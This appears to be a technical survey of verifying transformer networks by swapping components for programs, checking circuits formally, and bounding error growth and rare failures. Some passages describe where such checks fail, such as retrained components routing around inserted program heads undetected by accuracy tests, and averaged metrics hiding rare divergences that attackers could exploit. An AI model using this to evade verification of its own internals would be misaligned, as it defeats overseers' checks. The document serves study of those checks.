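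A learned detector can approximate a contract. Some detectors need only one dot product and a threshold, so they are fast enough to run on every token. In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such a detector can raise an alarm or trigger a fallback. Unlike a test for an integer, though, it makes mistakes, and someone has to estimate the error rate from examples.

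### What survives retraining

Most repairs to the xv6 proof were mechanical because most old code stays the same from one release to the next. But after a network is retrained, a proof about its old weights doesn't automatically apply to any part of the new network.

Light retraining seems to preserve much of what a network's parts do. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning, the further training of an existing model, reuses functions that neurons acquired earlier. Ahmad and colleagues found the same kind of counterweights in models before and after training to follow instructions. Descriptions of parts may therefore remain useful after finetuning, but exact claims about them still need to be rechecked.

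A model trained from scratch is harder to deal with, because engineers can't infer what a neuron does from the neuron in the same position in another model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares neurons across five models trained from different random starting weights, partly on the hypothesis that neurons that recur are more likely to have a single meaning. The bracket-counting failure appears in both sparse and dense models, which suggests that algorithms may recur more widely than individual neurons. If so, engineers could reuse a specification or a replacement program for the next model, but they would have to find the matching part again and repeat the checks.

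## Replacing attention heads and layers with programs

Even without contracts, researchers can replace part of a trained network with a program and measure what changes. Attention patterns are the easiest part to replace. A head's pattern determines how much it reads from each earlier token, and many heads follow a rule that fits in a line of code, such as always reading the previous token. A program head sets its pattern with such a rule, but learned weights still determine what it copies from those tokens, so even a perfect program replaces only part of the head.

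### Python programs for attention patterns

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write programs for the heads of four existing models, the largest of which was Llama-3B. They recorded each head's attention patterns on simple stories, gave Claude the strongest attention weights, and asked for a Python function to predict the pattern from the text alone. Claude revised each program once, after seeing where it had done best and worst. The resulting library of 1,664 programs, one per head, cost about $150.

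To score a program, they compared its weights with the head's for every pair of tokens:

overlap = (sum of the smaller weights) / (sum of the larger weights)

Suppose an attention head puts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens, and the program puts all its weight on the first. Adding up the smaller of the two weights for each token gives 0.7, and adding up the larger gives 1.3. The overlap is the first total divided by the second, or 0.54. In GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best match for more than 95% of heads was a program written for another head. Choosing the best program in the library raised TinyLlama's average overlap from 0.28 to 0.67. Many heads apparently follow the same few patterns, commonly reading mostly from the first token.

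Hayes and colleagues then put the programs into the running models, starting with the best matches. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across three of the models.

That figure should be compared with the effect of deleting the same heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion did more damage than the programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. The heads that programs match best seem to be mostly ones that contribute little. Programs of the wrong kind did far more damage than deletion, raising perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced.

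On question-answering tests, the models did about as well as before with 30–40% of their heads replaced. But in GPT-2, deleting the heads instead of replacing them gave nearly the same scores until about half were gone. This control casts doubt on Hayes and colleagues' conclusion that the programs capture the heads' function almost completely. Each test also had only 200 questions, too few to detect a drop of a few percentage points. The perplexity result in GPT-2 and Llama-3B is better evidence for the programs, although it comes from the same kind of stories that Claude saw when writing them.

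### An MLP described in English

An MLP has no attention pattern to imitate, so a replacement has to produce the MLP's whole output. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried to do this with English descriptions. They started with a transcoder, a wider network trained to imitate the MLP, for one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. Of the transcoder's 32,768 units, 32 were active at each token. One language model wrote a one-sentence description of each unit. Another read the description and the text and predicted how strongly the unit would respond. These predictions then replaced the activations calculated by the transcoder.

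The result was about as bad as setting the MLP's output to zero. The altered model predicted text no better than Pythia had after 10–15% of its training. The transcoder caused part of this loss, since using it without any descriptions already set the model back to about 25% of its training.

Paulo and Belrose explain the failure with some arithmetic. At each token, 32,736 units should be inactive. If the predictor wrongly activates just 1% of them, that gives

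0.01 × 32,736 ≈ 327 false activations

against at most 32 real ones, so more than nine in ten of the active units are wrong. To get the false activations down to 32, the predictor would have to be right about inactive units 99.9% of the time. It was actually right about 80% of the time, which means roughly 6,500 false activations per token.

Adjusting the predictions to match how rarely each unit should be active removed many false activations but also turned off units that should have been on. A description can therefore do well in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples and still fail as a replacement for the unit. The predictor was Llama 3 8B, which is weak by current standards, so a newer model might do much better with longer descriptions.

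### Translating a whole network

Small networks allow a more exact approach. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. "Select" determines which positions each position reads from, "aggregate" combines what it reads, and element-wise operations represent the MLPs' computations. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles such programs into transformer weights, which is easier than recovering a program from trained weights. Researchers can test their methods on the compiled networks because the algorithms are known.

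Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, proved that any transformer built like GPT-2 has an exact translation into a program, provided that a fixed linear operation can replace each rescaling step without changing the network's output, but the exact program is enormous.

The translation creates a variable for every route that information can take through the network. It starts with two, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. In a layer with four heads, each variable continues unchanged and also gains four versions, one moved by each head. If the MLP has a separate function for each variable, it adds a transformed version of all five. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of variables by ten, and after four layers there are 20,000. Each head also needs a comparison for every pair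 of variables it can read. For four layers, that comes to

4 × (2² + 20² + 200² + 2,000²) = 16,161,616

comparisons, which make up nearly all of the 16,201,616 lines in the program for one such network.

That network's task was to find the most frequent character in a string. Huang and colleagues removed the parts of the program that had little effect on the answer, working in stages so that they never had to write out the full program, and were left with three lines. Those lines calculate each character's share of the string, use the shares as scores, and choose the character with the highest score. A one-layer network trained on the same task translated into 56 lines, which shrank to an equivalent three.

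The theorem covers the full translation, not the three-line program. Huang and colleagues considered a shortened program faithful if, on at least 90% of random test inputs, it gave the network's answer at every position that counted in training. The readable program may therefore disagree with the network on up to 10% of those inputs.

They trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Whether they found a short program for a network depended largely on whether it could handle the longer inputs.

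| | Coped with longer inputs | Did not cope |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 translated | 0 of 3 translated |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 translated | 0 of 3 translated |

This is good evidence that some trained transformers carry out simple algorithms. It is less encouraging for retrofitting, because the unreliable networks are the ones nobody could translate into programs, though a failed translation could at least serve as a warning that a network is unreliable. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, but think it may contain short programs for particular tasks.

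#### Programs from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, looked for hidden states that formed a small number of clusters. In a network trained to add binary numbers, they found four. Four clusters can represent two bits, and here the bits were the current digit of the answer and the carry. The researchers' software tabulated how each step changed these bits and searched for short formulas that fitted the table. With clearer variable names, the result was:

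```python
next_digit = carry ^ c ^ d
next_carry = carry + c + d > 1
```

Here c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, and `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the usual method for adding binary numbers by hand.

The software recovered a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. It failed on some networks because noise put a few wrong entries in the table, and on others because the network stored information as continuous quantities instead of distinct states.

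Michaud and colleagues then rewrote the extracted adder in Dafny and proved that it correctly adds any two ten-bit numbers. The proof does not cover the network, which had only passed tests on random samples. There are just over a million pairs of ten-bit numbers, so they could easily have checked the network on all of them.

### Networks trained to be programs

Extraction is simple if a network's weights can only represent programs. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed a transformer with this restriction. Every variable has its own slot in the residual stream, so no component can overwrite another's output. Each attention head compares two named variables using a simple matching rule, copies a value from the nearest match and writes it to a new slot. The MLPs are lookup tables. The components therefore have named interfaces, which ordinary transformers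 lack.

One of the learned programs completes patterns using two heads. The first records which token came before each position. The second finds a position whose recorded token matches the current letter and copies the token at that position. Given "a 1 b 2 a", the program finds that 1 came after the earlier "a", so it outputs 1.

Training adjusts weights gradually, but a program has to make definite choices, such as which variable to read. Friedman and colleagues therefore begin training with a mixture of all the options and slowly narrow it to one. They then automatically convert the network into an equivalent Python program.

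A readable program can still be wrong. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) point out in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* that earlier work had scored each output token separately. Their best initial addition program got 75% of tokens right but only 2.7% of complete answers.

Another program, which counts how often each value occurs in a list, got every answer right on a random test set. An automatic solver then found that the program failed on a list of seven 4s, although the list was within the lengths and symbols used in training. The program counted the seven 4s correctly but answered six, because it could only give answers that had appeared in its training data, and no training example had the answer seven. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks. All five were right on all 335,922 possible lists of one to seven values drawn from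 six symbols.

That result covers the trained networks themselves over a complete declared domain, but it was one of the easier cases. Even after improving the training, the researchers still found wrong answers in six of their nine tasks. Some errors came from sharpening the choices. An addition network got 90.5% of complete answers right while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2% right.

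Larger programs are also hard to understand. Two programs that rank values by frequency each had more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues traced one wrong answer to a correct count that the program weighted unhelpfully when choosing its answer. They could explain particular errors this way but couldn't work out the whole ranking algorithm.

### Keeping a replacement in use

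After engineers replace part of a network, they often train the rest further to repair any loss of accuracy. This training can change what the new part does or make it unnecessary, a problem that verified software components don't have.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, copied the weights of a small addition network into a larger, untrained one, which they then trained on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. They had already worked out how the small network handled carries, including when two digits add up to 9 and produce a carry only if they receive one. They called this network verified, meaning that ablation experiments, rather than a proof, supported their account.

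The combined network learned both operations and made no errors on a million test questions. But 39 of the 48 inserted parts had acquired new functions. For example, some that had added pairs of digits now subtracted them as well. When Quirke and colleagues kept restoring the original weights during training, accuracy fell. They said they could not yet vouch for the combined network because they didn't fully understand its algorithm.

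*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports a less obvious problem, which is that retraining can teach other components to produce the right answers without the programs. Somani trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters on two tasks, choosing the right kind of closing quotation mark and the right kind of closing bracket, then replaced attention heads with programs and retrained the network. It soon gave the right answers again, but it also gave them with the program heads removed.

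Somani next changed the training to penalise the model for answering correctly when any one program head was missing. Each program head became necessary, but some of the work moved to a later head that was still neural. The programs stayed in use only after Somani also penalised correct answers when all of them were missing, and replaced the later head with a program.

An ordinary accuracy test can't detect when the rest of the model bypasses a program that has replaced an attention head, because the answers are still right. SeKVM, the partly verified version of Linux's hypervisor, can't be bypassed this way, because its new core controls every access to a virtual machine's data. The program has no such control, because all the model's components read from and write to the same residual stream.

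### A quote circuit in a GPT-2-sized network

Somani then moved to a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 144 attention heads, and looked for circuits that already performed the two tasks. A candidate circuit had to give the right answers with every other connection set to zero. In each of three rounds, Somani chose circuits using one set of prompts and then tested them once on new prompts.

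| Prompts used to choose the circuit | Quotation marks right on new prompts | Brackets right on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| 512 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| 768 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

The last bracket circuit was perfect only because it included all 144 heads. Both tasks need the same two steps, finding the opening mark and copying its type, so a difference in difficulty can't easily explain this result. The network seems to spread the computation across many more heads for brackets. The other near misses show that a circuit can be right on hundreds of prompts and fail on one of the next few hundred.

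Somani then stopped looking for an exact circuit in the trained network and built one for quotation marks. The declared domain was the 1,280 prompts from the last round, half with single quotation marks and half with double.

#### Making the network easier to check

Solvers work well on linear formulas but poorly on products of unknown quantities, most of which the network's designers can avoid. Somani's network used attention weights and activation functions made of straight-line pieces. Its 25 rescaling steps still involved division, so Somani gradually replaced them with fixed linear operations over 5,000 further training steps. The network's average prediction error on web text rose by only 0.0087, from 3.197 to 3.206.

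Attention scores were the remaining obstacle because they are products of unknown quantities, and program heads remove these products. Once the prompt is known, a program made of rules about tokens and positions gives a fixed attention pattern, and copying information in a fixed pattern is linear. In the 8,000-parameter network, removing the rescaling steps cut the number of logical statements per connection from about 113,000 to 66,000, and program heads cut it to 31,000.

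#### Training only the program heads

Somani installed programs in two heads and retrained the whole network. The first two attempts didn't restore perfect accuracy. Another attempt did, but the network again gave the same answers with both program heads removed.

This time, most of the bypass existed before retraining. Removing the same two heads from the network before any replacement left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, and retraining only extended the backup route to the other 24 prompts. The existing route is an example of the self-repair that makes ablation misleading.

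Somani therefore started again and froze every weight outside the program heads. Training could change only the weights that determine what these heads copy and how they add it to the residual stream. With the heads' output set to zero, those weights have no effect, so for every input x,

(trained network without program heads)(x) = (untrained network without program heads)(x)

where "untrained" means before this last stage of training. Training therefore can't create a new way around the programs or strengthen the old one. This follows from the design, so it holds for all text and not just the 1,280 prompts.

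With this method, the full network answered all 1,280 prompts correctly, and its perplexity on web text rose from 24.7 to 25.6. The old backup route remained, and the network still answered 1,256 prompts correctly with both program heads removed.

#### Four properties of three connections

Only one of the two program heads was necessary in the final circuit. Information passes from the token vectors to the first MLP, then to the program head, and then to the scores for the two quotation marks. This circuit has the same general structure as the quotation-mark circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a sparse transformer.

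Somani verified four properties of this circuit. In the table, C is the circuit, P is a short reference program that gives the right mark, and D is the set of 1,280 prompts.

| Property | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | C(x) = P(x) for every x in D | Holds for all 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | Changing text that is irrelevant to the task doesn't change the choice | Holds for all 1,280 prompts |
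| Edge necessity | Removing any one connection changes the choice for at least one x in D | Each removal changes 640 choices |
| Robustness | Small changes to the circuit's final vector don't change the choice | Holds for changes of up to 0.01 in every number |

A computer can check the first three properties by running through the list of prompts. Robustness needs a proof, because it covers infinitely many vectors. The proof is short because, without a rescaling step, the difference between the two scores is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final vector.

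Suppose that the vector had only two numbers, with weights of 3 and −2, and that the correct mark was ahead by 0.1. If each number can change by up to ε, the lead can shrink by at most 3ε + 2ε = 5ε. The choice is therefore safe as long as ε is below 0.02. In general, the limit is

lead ÷ (sum of the sizes of the weights)

Somani calculated this limit for every prompt, and the smallest was about 0.0151. The calculations used exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Checking all four properties took 67 seconds. In separate tests, the exact scores differed from the ordinary software's by at most about one part in 100 million, but Somani did not prove that the two always agree.

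#### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers the circuit with the rest of the network's contributions set to zero, but in actual use those contributions also affect the scores. Somani ran the complete network on the 1,280 prompts and got the right answers, but the backup route could have supplied most of them without the program.

The circuit also only chooses between two quotation marks, so the complete network could prefer some other token without contradicting the proof. The robustness result covers changes in the final vector but not rewordings of the prompt. Somani reports that the solver found a counterexample on a short input outside the 1,280 prompts, and claims nothing about prompts beyond that list. Somani also did not build a verified bracket circuit at this scale.

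### Original, surrogate or rebuilt network

Somani also tried checking explanations of circuits without changing the circuits themselves. For each circuit, taken from the sparse transformers, Somani trained a small surrogate network to imitate it, proposed a program, and used a solver to check whether the program and the surrogate could ever disagree within a limited domain. The bracket program passed. The quotation-mark program had matched every example in its dataset, but the solver found that it gave the wrong answer on a three-token input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The solver's proof is about the surrogate, so it extends to the circuit only where someone has compared the surrogate and the circuit on every input.

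The studies differ in the same way over which object they tested or proved something about.

| Study | Object | Evidence | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Existing models with some attention patterns replaced | Average scores | Samples of text and questions |
| Paulo and Belrose | An existing model with one MLP rewritten | Average prediction error | About 10,000 samples of text |
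| Huang and colleagues, full translation | The original network, if its rescaling is exactly linear | Proof | Every input the network accepts |
| Huang and colleagues, short program | A simplified surrogate | At least 90% agreement with the network | Random samples |
| Michaud and colleagues | A program extracted from a network | Proof | Every pair of ten-bit numbers |
| Lee and colleagues, counting task | Networks trained to be programs | A run on every input | 335,922 lists |
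| Quirke and colleagues | A new network containing an older one | Tests and ablation | A million questions |
| Somani, quotation marks | A circuit in a rebuilt network | Proof | 1,280 prompts |

Only the full RASP translation has a proof covering everything the original network does, and its 16 million lines are no easier to understand than the weights. The shorter programs are readable, but their proofs apply only to the program or to a network rebuilt around it.

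A proof about a rebuilt network is still useful if people run the rebuilt network. SeKVM's proof also depended on changing the system first, but its guarantee holds whatever the untrusted code does. Somani's guarantee covers only 1,280 prompts, and users will type others. For those, the only evidence that the rebuilt network behaves like the old one is that average perplexity rises only slightly, which could hide a large change on a few inputs.

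## Bounding the difference between the original and the altered network

A bound on how far the outputs of the original and altered networks can ever differ would be much stronger evidence than a small rise in average perplexity. Verified software doesn't need such a bound. Each of CompCert's passes, for example, preserves a program's behaviour exactly, so the whole sequence does too. But the programs that replace parts of a network are only approximate, so each one introduces a small error into the residual stream, which later layers can enlarge.

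### How errors grow from block to block

How much a transformer layer, often called a block, can enlarge an error depends on its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 2, inputs that differ by 0.01 produce outputs that differ by at most 0.02.

Suppose engineers replace every block B with an approximation B̂. Given the same input, the output of replacement number i differs from the original's by at most εᵢ. By the time the vectors reach block i, earlier errors have already separated them, so the original block receives x and the replacement receives x̂. To find the new difference, compare both outputs with what the replacement would have produced from x:

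|B̂(x̂) − B(x)| ≤ |B̂(x̂) − B̂(x)| + |B̂(x) − B(x)|

The first part on the right compares one block's outputs for two different inputs, so it is at most Lᵢ times the existing difference, where Lᵢ is the block's Lipschitz constant. The second part is at most εᵢ. Therefore

new difference ≤ Lᵢ × old difference + εᵢ

Both networks start from the same vector, so the first difference is zero. After three blocks, the output error is at most

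ε₁L₂L₃ + ε₂L₃ + ε₃

In general, the outputs of the original and altered networks differ by at most the sum of the block errors εᵢ, each multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all later blocks. The table shows this bound for a network of 12 blocks, each with an error of up to 0.01.

| Lipschitz constant of every block | Largest possible output error | Part due to the first block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
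| 1.5 | about 2.6 | about 0.86 |
| 2 | about 41 | about 20 |

If every ε is zero, the output error is zero whatever the Lipschitz constants are, so any number of exact software replacements can be combined.

If the outputs are scores for the possible next tokens, an error of 0.12 can't change the model's first choice as long as that choice leads by more than 0.24. An error of 41 could change almost any choice. When the constant is 2, the first block contributes half the total error and the last block contributes only 0.01, so engineers can use much rougher replacements near the end of a network than near the beginning.

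### Why the bound is pessimistic

The calculation multiplies worst cases that may never occur together. Suppose one block doubles the first number in a vector and halves the second, and the next block does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the bound allows an error to quadruple, even though the two blocks together return every error to its original size. Errors introduced by different blocks can also cancel, but the bound always adds their sizes.

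*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that ordinary dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. With large enough inputs, a tiny change can switch a head's attention from one token to another with very different contents. Any useful bound therefore has to restrict the inputs.

Engineers can tighten the bound by calculating each block's constant over only the vectors it can receive. They can also treat several blocks as one, which would give the doubling and halving blocks a joint constant of 1. Program heads also help, because their linear operations have constants that are easy to calculate.

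Another option is to train the network to have a small constant, but this reduces accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a 145-million-parameter transformer with a constant below 10. It predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they relaxed the limits enough to match the ordinary model, their upper bound on the constant rose to 10²⁶⁴. Yet the largest number inside that network was only 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so it was operating far from the worst case.

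### BlockCert

In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) proved the composition bound in Lean and applied it to GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama 3.2, the largest of which has about 3 billion parameters. The BlockCert software produces a replacement for each block, along with a certificate that records the replacement's error on a set of prompts and identifies the exact files used. Anyone can check the certificate by rerunning the measurements.

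The Lean theorem assumes that each εᵢ holds for every input. For TinyLlama, Andric measured the errors on four short prompts and ten more varied ones, 341 tokens in all. Andric acknowledges that the certificates don't cover any other text.

The replacements also had the same structure and weights as the original blocks, so the only errors came from small differences in how two pieces of software did the same arithmetic. The experiments therefore test the certificates, but they provide no evidence that a simpler or more readable block could replace an original one.

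Even for these near-copies, the theorem gives no useful limit. For the five TinyLlama blocks Andric reports in detail, the upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If all 21 blocks after the first had a constant of 160,000, the first block's measured error of 0.002 could grow to more than 10¹⁰⁶, but the largest difference Andric observed was about 2.13.

Another of Andric's experiments gives a better idea of how errors grow. Andric reduced the output of one MLP in TinyLlama to a third of its normal size to make the model refuse more harmful requests. This changed the block's output by up to 4.26, and six blocks later the difference had reached 42.23. If the error grew at an even rate, each block multiplied it by about 1.47. The middle row of the 12-block table is therefore fairly realistic for this edit, though other errors may grow faster or slower.

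### Verifying two networks side by side

A verifier can compare the outputs of the two networks directly instead of adding up errors block by block. Suppose the original computes 3x, the altered version computes 2.9x, and x lies between −1 and 1. Bounding the outputs separately gives ranges of −3 to 3 and −2.9 to 2.9, which would allow a difference of 5.9. But both networks receive the same x, so the difference is 0.1x, which is never more than 0.1. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of reasoning to compare a network with a pruned version of it.

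Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply a similar idea to circuits. They copy the network, fix every component outside the circuit at zero in the copy, and join the copy and the original into one larger network with a shared input. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to check whether any input in a given region makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. If the verifier proves that none does, the circuit matches the network within that tolerance throughout the region.

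To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the full network and works backwards from the last layer. It tries removing each component in turn and leaves it out only if the verifier can still prove agreement with the full network. The usual method runs the same search but tests agreement only on sample inputs.

Hadad and colleagues compared the two methods on small image networks. Each circuit had to work for three images and all slight variations of them. In most of the networks, the removable components were filters, each of which detects one pattern across an image.

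| Network's task | Components | Kept by sampling | Sampled circuits that passed verification | Kept with proof | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Runway position | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Objects and animals | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

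Sampling took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found disagreed with the full network somewhere in the region. The proved circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones.

The regions had to be small, because when Hadad and colleagues made the permitted changes to the digit images five times as large, the proved circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so almost none could be removed. The tolerances were also generous. In the three classification tasks, the guarantee covers only the score for the correct label, which could differ by 2 for the digits and objects and by 5 for the traffic signs, so the circuit could still choose a different label. The digit network has about 10,500 parameters, and none of the four networks is a transformer.

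#### Other values outside the circuit

Fixing the rest of the network at zero is somewhat arbitrary, because those components may never all be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also proved agreement when the components outside the circuit take any values the full network could give them for inputs in a region. Circuits found by setting these components to zero or to their averages passed this stricter test only 33% to 63% of the time.

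Hadad and colleagues also examined what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. A search that removes one component at a time can stop too early, because it never tries removing two components at once when their effects cancel out. They proved that this can't happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Proving both kinds of agreement together can ensure that additions never break the circuit, provided the regions meet certain conditions.

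### Checking a description step by step

Side-by-side verification compares only final outputs, so it can't show whether a program reaches its answer in the same way as the network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four axioms that a description of a network should satisfy. The description has to have the same number of steps as the network, and it needs a way to translate the network's vectors into concepts, such as "this clause contains x₁", and back.

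| | One step of the description at a time | The description from the start up to that step |
|---|---|---|
| Its intermediate result matches the network's | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Putting it into the network leaves the final answer unchanged | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Each axiom only has to hold with high probability for inputs from a chosen source, so researchers can check it on a random sample.

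Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a two-layer transformer that determines whether a logic formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables. They say the first layer reads the clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer test possible values of the variables, and the network outputs yes if any of these neurons is active enough.

They wrote two descriptions of what the neurons do. The simpler one failed to match the neurons' activity on about 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the more complicated one. But when they put each description into the network, the simpler one changed only 0.3% of the final answers, and the other 1.3%. Testing only the final answers would have made the less accurate description look better.

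Steps that each pass their own test may still fail together. If each step fails to match on at most 1% of inputs, 12 steps together can fail on up to 12%, and for 100 steps the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The rates add, without the multiplication in the Lipschitz bound, because a concept either matches exactly or doesn't, and an exact match leaves no error for later steps to enlarge. Palumbo and colleagues could derive a similar bound for replaceability only under strong extra assumptions.

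To demonstrate the problem, they made the description's first step replace 1% of clauses with random ones, which affected about one formula in ten. The one-step scores for the later steps didn't change, because those tests run each step on the network's own intermediate results. When they ran the whole description, its disagreement with the network's final answers rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

The results also depend on what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues tested an existing explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The explanation matched the network perfectly when they treated two intermediate results as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead compared the intermediate results rounded to one decimal place, the match failed completely at one step.

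### What averages hide about rare inputs

Perplexity is calculated from the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. If an altered model matches the original except at one token in 10,000, where it gives the correct token a probability of one in a million instead of one half, perplexity rises by only about 0.13%. Failures this severe on about one token in 370 would produce the whole rise that Somani measured, from 24.7 to 25.6, with every other prediction unchanged.

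An average can also stay the same because gains offset losses. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compressed language models could be about as accurate as the originals while getting different questions right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one test. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but got different questions right in 128 of those. In a separate experiment, Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on maths questions. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, although they disagreed on 17.7% of the questions.

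For long texts, some failures barely change perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that copy strings of 0s and 1s. It proves that if a typical transformer can confidently copy some endless string up to any length, it will copy some other long strings wrongly with almost the same perplexity. For instance, a model that has just copied 999 zeros may continue with another zero when the last digit should be 1. Even if it gave the 1 a probability of only one in a thousand, its perplexity would be about 1.007, where 1 is perfect. Gemma 3 4B, an existing language model, showed the same trend when asked to copy such strings.

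Researchers can instead look for the inputs on which two models differ most. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) did this for three published circuits, including the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. This circuit failed to reproduce the full model's behaviour on a significant fraction of inputs designed for that task.

Random tests are a poor way to find very rare failures. If two networks disagree seriously on one input in ten million, a million random tests have about a 90% chance of missing the disagreement. A service that handles a billion inputs a day would encounter it about a hundred times in that day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

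Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how likely rare outputs are in small transformers. The best was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the rare output and then corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. Researchers could use it to estimate how often an altered network disagrees with the original, but only after specifying how likely each input is. The estimate would not account for an attacker who finds one bad input and sends it every time, however rare it is in ordinary use.
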